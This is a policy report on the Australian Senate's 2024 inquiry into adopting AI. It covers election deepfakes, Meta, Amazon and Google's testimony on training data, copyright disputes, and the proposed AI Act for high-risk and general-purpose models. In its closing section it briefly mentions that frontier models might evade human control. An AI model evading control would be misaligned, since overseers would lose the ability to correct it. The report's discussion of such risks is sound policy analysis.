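# The Australian Senate's 2024 Inquiry into Adopting Artificial Intelligence

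## What was the committee, and how did its inquiry run?

The Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament. Six senators sat on it, including the chair, Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party. Between March and November 2024, they examined the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) in Australia and what the government should do about it. They published an interim report on AI and elections in October and a final report in November. The final report made 13 recommendations, including a single AI law for the whole economy.

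The Senate creates a select committee for one inquiry and sets its subject and deadline. The committee ends once it has reported. It can invite written submissions, summon witnesses, demand documents and question people in public. Its members can put questions on notice, which witnesses answer in writing after the hearing. The committee cannot make law, and the government does not have to follow its advice, though by convention ministers reply formally.

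Senators who disagree with the majority can have a dissenting report printed with the committee's report, and those who broadly accept the report but want to add to it can include additional comments. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, published with the final report, the independent senator David Pocock (2024) supported all the chair's recommendations but thought that some should "go further, faster".

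### Australian AI policy in 2024

Australia had no dedicated AI law when the inquiry began. Since 2019 the government had relied on voluntary ethics principles for companies and agencies. In January 2024, after a public consultation, the industry department conceded that "existing laws do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". The committee's two members from the opposition Liberal-National Coalition, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, later cited this statement in their *Dissenting report* to the final report and complained that ministers had done nothing about it for ten months.

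On 4 September 2024, when the inquiry was almost over, the government published a paper proposing mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, with three options for enacting them. The guardrails would be binding duties of testing, transparency and accountability. High-risk AI is AI whose possible harm to people or society is serious enough to justify special legal duties. The proposals were not binding, and consultation on them ran until October, so the senators were writing their advice while the government was still deciding what to do.

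The term "general-purpose AI model" comes from that debate and recurs throughout the inquiry. It means a model that can be used for many tasks, including some its developers never intended. The best-known kind is the large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to recognise and produce human-like writing. *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of the final report by the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, gives the example of a single language system that can serve as the base for chatbots, advertising generators, translation tools and decision-making aids. This range of uses makes it difficult to apply a law built around high-risk uses, because the developer cannot know every use in advance.

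### How the committee arose

The Coalition had asked for an inquiry first. On 18 March 2024 McGrath, a Queensland senator, moved to set up a joint select committee on the opportunities and risks of AI, with members from both houses of Parliament. Labor and the Greens voted the motion down. McGrath (2024), in *Labor & Greens Reject Inquiry Into Artificial Intelligence*, accused both parties of putting their heads "in a bucket of sand". Pocock abstained, according to David Pocock's *Voting Record*. Eight days later, on 26 March, the Senate created a committee of its own. (A joint committee did follow in 2026, when the government backed what the Liberal Party, in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, called the opposition's initiative.)

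The Senate gave the new committee seven terms of reference:

- trends and opportunities in AI, especially generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error
- how other countries were reducing the risks
- uses of AI that could benefit citizens, the environment or the economy
- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia
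- threats from generative AI to democracy and to trust in institutions
- the environmental impact of AI

The Senate Committee Office's *Select Committees* (2024) lists the first members: Sheldon and Fatima Payman for Labor, McGrath and Reynolds for the Coalition, David Shoebridge for the Greens, and Pocock as an independent. The members elected Sheldon chair and Shoebridge deputy chair on 28 March. Lisa Darmanin, also of Labor, replaced Payman on 4 July, so the party balance did not change. With two of the six seats, Labor held the chair but needed votes from outside the party for a majority.

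The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of public hearings. Five were in Canberra, on 20 May, 16 and 17 July, 16 August and 11 September 2024, and one was in Sydney, on 21 May. The witnesses included academics, government agencies, unions and industry bodies. Google, Meta and Amazon also appeared, and their answers annoyed senators of every party.

The original deadline was 19 September. Two days earlier, the Senate extended the inquiry to 26 November so that the committee could see how generative AI affected the United States election of 5 November. Australia was due to hold its own election by May 2025, and the American campaign offered a recent example from a large democracy. But the extension pushed the final report into the last sitting week of 2024, which left little time to legislate before Australians voted.

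### The interim report on elections

The interim report of October 2024 is mostly about deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered to show people saying or doing things they never said or did. The central evidence came from Tom Rogers, then Electoral Commissioner and head of the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections. He described several cases from earlier that year. Before the New Hampshire primary, an automated phone call in what seemed to be a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. In Indonesia, a deepfake showed the dead former president Suharto endorsing his old party. South Korea had banned campaign deepfakes for the 90 days before its April election, and its election commission reportedly found 388 items that broke the ban.

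Rogers then explained how little Australian law could do about such material. The Commonwealth Electoral Act requires electoral advertising to carry an authorisation identifying who is responsible for it. Section 329 separately prohibits material likely to mislead people about casting their vote, but the courts have read it narrowly. A deepfake that sent voters to the wrong polling place might be an offence, but one that showed the prime minister saying something he never said would be lawful if it carried the authorisation. The prime minister's main recourse would be to go to court.

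Rogers also did not want the AEC to police such content. The commissioner saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if its staff had to rule on the truth of political claims, and was willing to act only on falsehoods about the voting process, such as where, when and how to vote. Rogers said that even in those cases the AEC lacked the legal tools and technical ability to deal with AI-generated fakes.

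The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence drew mixed conclusions from this evidence. In *Impacts of AI on democracy*, the main chapter of its interim report, it called attempts at AI disinformation in the coming federal election a "near certainty". It thought a South Korean-style ban worth considering, but judged that there was too little time to design one properly. It also listed unsolved problems. A ban would have to exempt parody, satire and legitimate uses of AI, and be compatible with the freedom of political communication that Australian courts find implied in the Constitution. The AEC was reluctant to enforce a ban, so another body might have to. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney had told the committee that the South Korean scheme also depended on a well-funded regulator and close enough contact with social media companies to get material taken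 down fast.

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Interim report* (2024) accordingly put the voluntary steps first and the law later. Its five recommendations were:

1. The government should introduce voluntary codes on watermarking and credentialling AI-generated content before the next federal election.
2. It should review possible rules for political deepfakes, including mandatory codes for AI developers and publishers and bans during election periods, in time to legislate before the election of the 49th Parliament.
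3. Any law restricting AI-generated political material should fit with the mandatory guardrails, with a bill on misinformation then before Parliament, and with planned laws on truth in political advertising.
4. The mandatory guardrails should also apply to AI systems used in electoral or political settings.
5. The government should examine ways to improve AI literacy, among parliamentarians and public servants as well as the general public.

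The 2025 election chose the 48th Parliament, so in recommendation 2 the committee gave the government until the following election, due by 2028.

Recommendation 1 was a stopgap in which the committee had little faith. Watermarking embeds a signal in an image, recording or text to identify it as AI-generated, often in a form that only software can read. Credentialling attaches a record of who made a file and with what tools. Both help honest publishers show where their material came from, but people who want to deceive can remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one, and ordinary viewers can't detect an invisible watermark. The committee doubted that voluntary codes would ever deliver a robust scheme.

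### Objections from three sides

Only the two Labor senators accepted the interim report as it stood. Jennifer Dudley-Nicholson of Australian Associated Press noted in *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* that the other four members all objected to it, though they wanted opposite things.

Shoebridge complained that every remedy would come too late. In *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, Shoebridge (2024) proposed a temporary ban on unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates. The ban would have run from the issue of the writs, the formal orders that start an election, until the day after the vote. It would have exempted parody, satire, fair criticism and news reporting, and expired when the new Parliament began. These limits answer much of the committee's worry about free speech, but the proposal does not settle who would enforce the ban, which was the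 harder problem on Rogers's evidence.

Pocock called for a much broader law in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, on the interim report. It would ban any generative AI content in election material before the 2025 vote, with mandatory codes to follow. Pocock argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without the technology and could hold one more while Parliament worked out the rules. The senator also posted two fake videos in which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, agreed to ban gambling advertising, as Fraser Barton reported in *Senator renews calls for AI ban in election campaigning*. A total ban is simpler to state than Shoebridge's, but it would also cover harmless material, such as an AI-drawn background in a leaflet.

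In October, McGrath and Reynolds objected from the other side for the Coalition. Their first *Dissenting report* strongly opposed recommendation 3 because it assumed laws on misinformation and on truth in political advertising, both of which they regarded as censorship. They held back their final view on recommendations 1 and 4 until after the American election. After the election, the committee found that AI "appears not to have had a significant impact" on the election's course or outcome. Some of the most notable disinformation, such as fake videos of ballot fraud, had not involved AI. The committee nevertheless stood by its five recommendations. McGrath and Reynolds concluded that AI disinformation was unlikely to be an imminent risk to Australian democracy. They now opposed recommendations 1 and 3, agreed with 2 and 4, and did not oppose 5.

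McGrath and Reynolds' most practical argument was about definitions. A code or ban on AI content needs a clear definition of AI, and the committee's own covered any engineered system that generates "predictive outputs" such as content or recommendations without explicit programming. They pointed out that this could include predictive text and routine image adjustments, and so nearly every modern leaflet or advertisement. If campaigns could be penalised for leaving a label off, they would label everything, and voters would learn nothing from the labels.

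This is a persuasive argument against compulsory labels. It is weaker against recommendation 1, because a voluntary code carries no penalty and so gives campaigns less reason to over-label. It is also weak against a rule aimed at deception, because a video that falsely shows a candidate confessing to a crime is deceptive regardless of which software made it.

### What became of the election recommendations

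The government's main answer was the Electoral Communications Bill, which it introduced on 18 November 2024, eight days before the committee's final deadline. The bill would have prohibited electoral material that was inaccurate and misleading to a material extent, including deepfakes. It would also have required a statement on material created or substantially modified with digital technology. But as Joseph Brookes (2024) reported in *Govt's election deepfake ban to 'languish' until 2026*, the prohibition would not take effect until 2026. Only the labelling rule, which was open to the Coalition's objection about definitions, could have applied at the 2025 election.

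In the final report, Pocock asked for amendments that would ban AI in electoral matter before that vote. The Parliament of Australia's page on the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (2024) shows that the House of Representatives got only as far as opening the second-reading debate, in which members consider a bill's principles, and that the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved on 28 March 2025. The misinformation bill named in recommendation 3 had already been abandoned. Sophie Dawson and James Sexton (2025), writing for a law firm, date this to 24 November 2024 and attribute it to opposition in the Senate.

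Australians therefore voted in 2025 under the law that Rogers had described. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a federal body that monitors threats to elections, then reviewed the election. The Australian Electoral Commission announced the taskforce's formal advice in *Taskforce provides assurance on the 2025 federal election* (2025). In its April 2026 response to the committee, the Australian Government (2026) reported the taskforce's finding that AI had not interfered with the delivery of the election and was not likely to have affected Australians' trust in the results.

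The taskforce's finding is reassuring about the matters the AEC is responsible for, but it does not rule out that people used deepfakes or that some of these changed voters' opinions of a candidate, as Shoebridge and Pocock had feared. Still, the taskforce did not find the damage to public trust that several witnesses had predicted, which makes the Coalition's doubt about an imminent danger seem more reasonable.

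In the same response, the government reported little progress on the voluntary codes. The closest measure was a guide for businesses on being open about AI-generated content. The National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI adoption, released it in December 2025, months after the vote. Recommendation 4 could not be applied because it depended on guardrails that the government had not enacted; the government was now relying on existing laws. There was more progress on literacy. The AEC expanded "Stop and Consider", a campaign that teaches voters to question what they see online. The campaign had cost about two cents per elector when Rogers described it to the committee. The government also promised a national media literacy strategy.

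The government put off any decision on deepfake laws until the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters, which reviews each federal election, had finished its inquiry into the 2025 vote. That committee released an interim report with 14 recommendations in mid-2026, according to The Southern Wire's *Electoral committee warns of 'assault on democracy'* (2026).

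## What did Meta, Amazon and Google say about their training data, and what followed for copyright?

The interim report was about people who use AI to deceive voters. In the final report, the senators examined the companies that build general-purpose models, especially their training data, which is the text, images and recordings a model learns from. Executives from Meta, Amazon and Google answered questions at public hearings, where they made most of their admissions. The companies later sent written answers to questions on notice, which contained most of their refusals. The Australian Senate (2024) printed the witness list and a log of the written answers with the final report.

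| Company | Hearing in Canberra | Witnesses | Last written answers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16 August 2024 | Nicole Foster (global AI policy), Matt Levey (public policy, Australia and New Zealand) | 9 October 2024 |
| Google | 16 August 2024 | Tulsee Doshi (product management, Google DeepMind), Lucinda Longcroft (government affairs, Australia and New Zealand) | 20 September 2024 |
| Meta | 11 September 2024 | Melinda Claybaugh (global privacy policy), Simon Milner (public policy, Asia-Pacific) | 24 October 2024 |

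Meta's last answers reached the committee about a month before the final report, which left little time for another round of questions.

### Personal data

The senators asked all three companies how they scrape the web, which means using automated programs to copy material from websites in bulk. The committee summarised their written replies in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. Each company said that it trains on publicly available information and that website owners can keep its programs away with a robots.txt file. This file lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should leave alone. But only the person who runs a website can add one, so people whose photographs or novels appear on someone else's site don't have that control.

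The companies also hold vast amounts of data from their own services, and the questioning about this data was more heated. Sheldon asked whether Meta had trained its AI on Australians' posts from as far back as 2007. Claybaugh replied, "we have not done that". Shoebridge then suggested that Meta had taken every photo and text posted on Facebook and Instagram since 2007, unless the user had deliberately made it private. Claybaugh answered, "Correct", as Evans (2024) reported in *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*.

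Claybaugh said Meta did not use data from the accounts of under-18s, but conceded it did use public photos of children posted by adults, including those on Sheldon's account. Claybaugh could not say what happened to posts made by children who had since turned 18.

Meta later confirmed in writing that it had trained on public posts dating back to 2007, but did not say whether it had also trained on private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp. This omission does not show that it had, though a denial would have settled the matter. The committee also complained that Meta had not answered its question about parents' photos of their children. The written answers did not address that question, but Claybaugh had already answered it at the hearing.

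Amazon's clearest admission also came in person, when Levey confirmed that the company had used a "limited number of voice recordings" from its Alexa home devices to train its AI products and "improve the service". When the senators followed up in writing, Amazon referred them to its terms of use and privacy policy, which the committee said left most of the questions unanswered. It is therefore unclear how many recordings Amazon used, or whether it used them to train a large language model or only to help Alexa recognise speech.

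Doshi said that Google does not train on the data of its Cloud and Workspace customers, who are mostly organisations, unless they opt in or give written permission. When asked about Gmail and Google Books, Doshi said only that Google's models learn from "publicly available information from the web". The senators then sent Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google repeated its general answer and cited its privacy policy. Taken literally, that answer rules out private emails but not public material on Google's own services, such as YouTube videos.

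Google's promise to Cloud and Workspace customers is an opt-in rule, which means it may not use their data until they agree. Under an opt-out rule, a company uses the data unless the person objects. Few people change a default setting, so the rule largely determines how much data a company gets. People also have to know that they can object, and the committee cited an estimate that an average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter.

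The committee described the companies' other uses of customer data as opt-out, which overstated the choice Meta gave Australians. Meta let European users object to AI training while leaving their posts public, but Australians could only opt out by hiding their posts from the public. Claybaugh said Meta offered the European option because of an unsettled legal question there. Shoebridge took this as proof that Australians would have had the same protection if their Parliament had passed similar privacy laws.

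Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos* that Milner defended Meta's approach by saying that more local data could reduce bias in AI and that a compulsory opt-in at every turn would be "extremely annoying" for most people. Constant pop-ups would be annoying, but Meta could have asked its users once. Milner also admitted that Meta's 20,000-word privacy policy was onerous.

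Sheldon said that if privacy law allowed what Meta had done, the law should change. Yet none of the 13 recommendations deals directly with training on personal data. The committee used this evidence mainly to support its case for listing general-purpose models as high-risk. In its 2026 response, the Australian Government said the Attorney-General was working on a modernised Privacy Act that would update privacy protections and make it easier to adopt AI.

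### Copyright works

Copyright gives the creator of a book, song, photograph or computer program the exclusive right to copy it and to license others to do so. To train a model, a developer has to gather works into a dataset, which involves copying on a huge scale. The senators therefore asked each company whether it trained on copyright works without permission or payment. The committee set out the replies in the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*.

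Google came closest to answering directly. Longcroft told the August hearing that copyright in most countries lasts for at least 70 years after an author's death or a work's publication. Longcroft said a model trained only on older works would therefore have little information about modern events or social issues such as LGBTQI rights, and its answers would be biased or have gaps. The committee took this as a concession that Google does train on copyright works without permission or payment. Longcroft's argument supports training on recent works more than it supports using them for free, because licensed works would fill the same gaps. However, it would be hard to negotiate with the owner of every page on the web.

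Amazon declined to say what data it trained on. It wrote that it does not disclose specific sources but that, as a rights holder itself, it takes copyright concerns seriously. The committee cited this response alongside a former executive's allegation that Amazon had told its language-model teams to ignore copyright law. Amazon also declined to say whether it trained on the copyright works it distributes through Kindle and Audible, and Google declined to say the same about YouTube and YouTube Music.

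Meta wrote that it could not document each item in its training data, and that the volume of material made it "impossible to definitively know" whether a given item was protected. At the time, it faced lawsuits in the United States over its use of a database of more than 200,000 pirated books, including up to 18,000 Australian works. Meta is right that checking the status of billions of items would be very hard, but a company can name the main collections it used without doing so. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, a union for journalists and performers, had asked for little more than this. It wanted public summaries of training datasets so that creators could find out whether their work was included.

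Doshi gave a different reason for secrecy. She told senators that Google had to balance openness against users' privacy and the protection of intellectual property that keeps the industry competitive. The committee called this hypocrisy, because Google was protecting its own intellectual property while refusing to say whose it had used. Other developers were secretive too. In May 2024 Stanford University researchers scored leading models on 100 measures of transparency. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Developers across the industry disclosed least about their data.

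### Why Australian law is stricter

In the United States, developers defend themselves with fair use, a flexible exception that courts can apply to new kinds of copying if they judge the use fair. Australia has fair dealing instead (the committee's chapter loosely calls it "fair use"). An Australian defendant must first show that the copying served one of the purposes listed in the Copyright Act, such as research or study, criticism or review, or parody or satire. If it did, the court then decides whether it was fair.

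The Australian Copyright Council, which represents creators' organisations, thought that commercial scraping would probably fail this test. Training a chatbot does not fit easily under any of the listed purposes. Even if it did, the council doubted that a court would consider it fair to copy works without a licence or payment to build a product that competes with them. Anyone who sues also faces the difficulty that the Act covers copying done in Australia, so a company that assembled its dataset and trained its model on servers overseas could argue that Australian law does not apply.

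The Schools and TAFE Copyright Advisory Group, which deals with copyright for schools and public vocational colleges, saw the stricter law as a serious obstacle to developing and using AI in Australia. It wanted reforms to "level the playing field" with other countries. Foster of Amazon argued for wider access on cultural grounds, saying that models must be trained on Australian content to represent Australian society. But when the senators asked in writing whether this concern extended to paying Australian creators, Amazon did not respond. The committee called the cultural argument "farcical". That seems too harsh, because a model trained on little Australian writing would probably be less accurate about Australia. But it doesn't follow that writers should supply the material unpaid.

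The screenwriters', editors', designers' and cinematographers' guilds proposed that developers should need permission to train on a work, and should pay royalties when they sold outputs based on it. Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for authors, publishers and artists, replied to the schools' group that developers could already license a vast range of material. It added that Britain had recently rejected a wider copyright exception, and that more than 24 copyright cases against AI developers were under way in the United States, so the law there was not settled.

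Creators also feared for their incomes. In one survey, 94 per cent of responding members of the Australian Writers' Guild expected AI to harm their livelihoods. In another, 82 per cent of music creators thought it might leave them unable to make a living from their work. These figures measure fears rather than actual losses. However, 43 per cent of composers in a Creative Australia survey expected AI to increase their own opportunities to earn.

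Senators also heard about AI outputs. If a model reproduces a substantial part of a protected work, the user may be liable, and so may the company that runs the model if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Foster said that developers can suppress a model's memory to stop it outputting copyright content. The committee was sceptical, noting that Amazon promises to cover customers against copyright claims but excludes outputs that the customers should have known might infringe. The exclusion suggests that Amazon thinks infringing outputs are possible, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

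### "Unprecedented theft"

The committee made three recommendations on copyright:

- **Recommendation 8:** The government should keep consulting creative workers and rights holders, through its Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG), on solutions to the "unprecedented theft of their work" by multinational technology companies.
- **Recommendation 9:** It should require AI developers to be open about the copyright works in their training data, and to license and pay for them.
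- **Recommendation 10:** It should urgently consult the creative industry on a way to pay creators for commercial AI outputs based on their work.

Recommendation 8 added little, because the Attorney-General's Department had already set up CAIRG in December 2023. Recommendation 9 was the strongest, because creators can hardly sue over copying if they cannot find out what a company copied. Recommendation 10 is harder to put into practice. A developer can pay for a novel once, when it enters a dataset, but it is difficult to work out how much that novel contributed to a particular paragraph a model later produces, and the committee did not propose a method for doing so.

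Sheldon defended the recommendations in the same strong language, calling the companies "pirates", as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright 'pirates'*. The committee was more careful in its legal analysis. It found that unlicensed training was "likely to amount to a breach of copyright" in Australia, but acknowledged that the questions were complex. It also wrote that if the "widespread theft" of creative works was not already unlawful, "then it should be".

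Calling unlicensed training "theft" is therefore a moral judgement that goes further than the committee's legal conclusion. Copyright infringement and theft are different wrongs in law, and the committee cited no Australian court ruling that training infringes copyright. This legal uncertainty also affects what creators need. If unlicensed training is already illegal, they mainly need disclosure and affordable enforcement, but if it is legal or happens beyond the reach of Australian law, they need new legislation.

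The Coalition senators wrote more guardedly of "potential violations" of copyright law. McGrath and Reynolds supported Recommendation 10 outright. On Recommendation 8, they said they opposed breaches of the Copyright Act, whether intentional or not, but did not comment on the consultation. On Recommendation 9, they called on developers to be upfront about the works they use, without endorsing a legal duty to do so.

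Shoebridge, for the Greens, raised a problem that Recommendations 8 to 10 do not address. Many witnesses had described companies treating old contracts, some signed before generative AI existed, as permission to train on a creator's work or clone a performer's voice. A rule against unlicensed training does not help in these cases, because the company can claim to have consent. Shoebridge proposed regulatory guidance to stop companies from unfairly using contracts to acquire people's work, likeness or personal attributes for AI.

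Pocock wanted a bill to amend the Copyright Act to strengthen the prohibitions on infringement and clarify how the law applies to generative AI. Pocock also wanted the government to fund a copyright register and more enforcement. A register would partly address Meta's complaint that nobody can tell what is protected. But copyright in Australia does not require registration, so a developer could not assume that an unlisted work was free to use.

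### What the government did

The government's clearest decision was to reject a text and data mining exception, which the technology companies wanted. The exception would allow developers to copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without permission. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had raised the idea in 2025. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out that October, according to Copyright Agency's *Productivity Commission reports released*. Rowland said that the two industries should now find "sensible and workable solutions", according to Arts Review's *Federal Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*.

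In its final report that December, the commission found no current case for overhauling copyright law to help AI. The Music's *ARIA Welcome Productivity Commission's Data Mining Findings* reports that the recording industry welcomed this finding. But the commission suggested that a future review could ask whether copyright was still a barrier to training on openly available material.

Rowland's decision protected creators from losing rights, but it gave them no new ones. It left the existing law in place, with the same doubts about fair dealing and overseas training. Rowland sent the remaining work to CAIRG, with three priorities:

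- how licensing could support AI development in Australia
- how copyright applies to material made with AI
- how to make enforcement cheaper, possibly through a small claims forum

These priorities only partly match what the senators had asked for. The consultation fulfils Recommendation 8, and the work on licensing relates to the second half of Recommendation 9. A small claims forum would help with Pocock's call for better enforcement. But the priorities do not include a duty to disclose training data, and without disclosure a creator who can sue cheaply may still have no evidence. The group's consultation paper also did not cover payment for past training. In its *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), Copyright Agency said it would pursue compensation separately.

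In April 2026 the Australian Government was still considering the group's feedback. Its response to the committee did not include a new duty to disclose or pay for training data, a royalty scheme for AI outputs, the contract guidance that Shoebridge wanted, or Pocock's bill and register. The government said it might consult on other copyright issues later, and that its consultations on the next National Cultural Policy would consider the effects of AI on creative work.

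Parliament has since established a new joint committee on AI. It was created on 20 August 2026 and set a deadline of 14 September for submissions, according to a petition on the campaigning site GetUp. The law firm Clayton Utz explains in *From patchwork to playbook* that the committee's mandate covers the economic and legal sides of AI. That is broad enough for its members to take up disclosure and payment if they choose.

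## Why did the committee want an AI Act, and general-purpose models listed as high-risk?

The committee wanted an AI Act because it thought the threats from high-risk AI were too broad for piecemeal changes to existing laws. It wanted general-purpose models listed as high-risk partly because of the companies' evasive answers about training data. The first three recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) set out this plan:

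- **Recommendation 1:** The government should introduce "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" for high-risk uses of AI, in line with Option 3 of its proposals paper.
- **Recommendation 2:** The law should define high-risk uses by principles, with an open list of examples.
- **Recommendation 3:** The list should include general-purpose models, such as large language models.

### The guardrails and the options for enacting them

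In the proposals paper, the industry department set out ten duties for organisations that develop high-risk AI or deploy it, which means using it to provide a product or service. In brief, they would have to:

1. set up and publish a process for accountability and compliance
2. identify and reduce risks
3. secure their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
4. test AI before release and monitor it afterwards
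5. keep it under meaningful human oversight
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its output
7. let affected people challenge how it is used or what it decides
8. share information about data, models and risks with others in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. undergo assessments to certify that they comply

The department offered three ways to make these duties binding. Option 1 was to write them into existing laws, one field at a time. Option 2 was to define the guardrails once in framework legislation, then amend other laws so existing regulators could enforce them. Option 3 was an AI Act, a single law for the whole economy with its own enforcement and possibly its own regulator.

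### The case for a single law

In the report's chapter on regulation, the committee rejected Option 1 but saw merit in the other two. Its main worry was fragmentation, because some rights could "fall through the cracks" if the government reformed one field at a time. If Parliament amended credit law first, for example, a person refused a loan by an AI system could challenge the decision, but a person refused a flat by a similar system could not. The committee also thought it impractical to keep updating many statutes as the technology changed.

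The proposals paper supported this view by listing weaknesses in existing law. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that humans make decisions, so it is unclear who is responsible when a machine does. People may also be unable to prove their case if they cannot find out how the system worked.

The committee's other argument, that an AI Act would fit with the approaches of the European Union, Canada, Britain and the United States, was weaker. The EU's law had come into force in August 2024 and the US state of Colorado had passed one, but Canada's was still a bill and Britain had only promised to legislate. The US federal government had an executive order, which relied more on guidelines than on EU-style enforcement. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and President Donald Trump revoked the American order that month.

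Several witnesses preferred to start with the laws Australia already had. The Financial Services Council did not want AI companies "unduly burdened with red tape" where industry-specific rules already dealt with the risks. The Governance Institute of Australia said the government could adapt the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law. DIGI, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, urged ministers to clarify and strengthen existing rules before writing any specifically for AI.

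The committee remarked that such arguments about duplication came "particularly from the big tech companies". That was a little unfair, because the public broadcaster SBS raised the same concern. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told senators that discrimination law already covers new technology and that Parliament should write new rules only to fill the gaps.

Finlay's position is close to the committee's. The senators accepted that some existing laws would need amending even with an AI Act, and admitted the Act could create "undesirable duplication". They asked the government to minimise this but did not say how. An Act could, for example, exempt a bank from a guardrail if financial law already imposed an equivalent duty. The committee and the defenders of existing law disagreed mainly about what to do while the gaps in that law were still uncertain. The committee wanted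 general protection first and exceptions later, whereas the defenders wanted proof of a gap before Parliament acted.

### The other senators' objections

Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds regarded an AI Act as a last resort. They wanted to protect cyber security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without losing AI's opportunities. They had also criticised ministers for ten months of inaction. Treating an Act as a last resort is compatible with that criticism if existing laws are adequate, but the Coalition senators made no recommendations of their own, as the Australian Government later pointed out.

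Shoebridge, for the Greens, complained that a focus on high-risk AI would miss ordinary uses. This is a fair criticism of any threshold, because a system that gives slightly worse service to millions of people may never count as high-risk, although the total harm is large. But without a threshold, the guardrails would also apply to spam filters and spellcheckers. The committee favoured a risk-based law because it would leave harmless uses alone.

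Pocock agreed with the committee about the law but wanted it immediately. The government had been consulting since June 2023, and an election was due within six months. The case for waiting was that the department had only just finished collecting comments on its proposals, including on what "high-risk" should mean.

### Principles with an open list

The department had proposed to judge whether a use of AI was high-risk by the severity and extent of its possible effects on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, on groups, and on the wider economy and society. The alternative was to list high-risk uses in the law.

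The committee wanted to define high-risk uses of AI with both a list and a set of principles. It feared that a list alone would leave out dangerous uses, especially new ones, and that principles alone would leave businesses uncertain. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies, supported the combination.

McGrath and Reynolds replied that if the principles are sound, the list is redundant. They are logically right, because the law would already cover any use that meets the principles, and no other use should be on the list. But someone has to apply the principles, and a small company without a lawyer may find it hard to judge whether an effect on legal rights is "significant". A list settles the common cases before a regulator or court has ruled on them.

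This defence works for examples that plainly meet the principles, but less well for general-purpose models, because whether they are high-risk depends on how people use them.

### Putting a model on a list of uses

The committee gave several reasons for listing general-purpose models as high-risk (Recommendation 3). It said the models were opaque and people could use them in a huge range of ways. It also said the companies behind them had great market power and a "record of aversion to accountability", had taken copyright works and personal data without consent, and had avoided the senators' questions.

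Most of these are complaints about Meta, Amazon and Google. They may justify stricter competition, privacy or copyright law, but they do not show that a language model is dangerous, and they would not apply to a university that built one openly from licensed text. The stronger grounds are that a fault in one model can spread to thousands of products, and that the businesses selling those products usually cannot inspect the model to find it. The government's earlier consultation had also raised concern that risk-based laws could miss unpredictable dangers, particularly from the most advanced general-purpose models.

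The companies objected that the guardrails would be burdensome. The committee answered that any firm with the resources to develop such a model could afford to comply. This is convincing in Google's case, but the recommendation set no threshold for size or capability, so it would also have covered small developers.

Classifying AI as high-risk by its use is also difficult for general-purpose models, which have many possible uses. The department had therefore proposed a separate high-risk category for advanced general-purpose models whose uses and risks nobody can fully foresee. It asked whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models, and what measure, such as the computing power used in training, could identify the high-risk ones.

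The EU's AI Act also keeps its list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, separate from its rules for developers of general-purpose models. These developers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The committee quoted a description of the EU law from Universities Australia that left out these rules for models.

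### A customer-service bot

The distinction matters most to businesses that use a model somebody else built. For example, a plumbing-supplies shop with ten staff might pay for access to a large language model and set it up to answer customers' questions about stock, deliveries and refunds.

Only the developer could carry out many of the guardrails. It alone knows what went into the training data, and it is best placed to test the model for biased or dangerous output, protect it from theft and tell the shop about its known weaknesses. For its own service, the shop would have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, check that the chatbot states the refund policy correctly, keep records and give customers a way to reach a person.

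Under the department's principles, the shop would probably have none of these duties, because a bot that answers questions about taps is unlikely to do serious harm. Consumer law would still apply if the bot misled someone about a refund. A power company might have these duties if it used the same model to decide which customers in debt to disconnect.

However, if Parliament put large language models on a list of high-risk *uses*, a court could decide that anyone who uses one is engaged in a high-risk use. The shop would then have to meet all ten guardrails. The committee probably did not intend this, since it wrote only of holding "developers" to higher standards, but the law would have to make that clear. It would also have to specify whether the shop becomes a developer if it retrains the model on its own chat records, because the department's definition of a developer included people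 who adapt models.

### Catastrophic risk and the missing safety institute

The committee also discussed frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which might help people design chemical weapons or might evade human control. In November 2023 Australia had joined 27 other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Good Ancestors, an Australian group that works on AI safety policy, told the inquiry that by signing, Australia had committed to developing tools for safety research and ways to evaluate these models.

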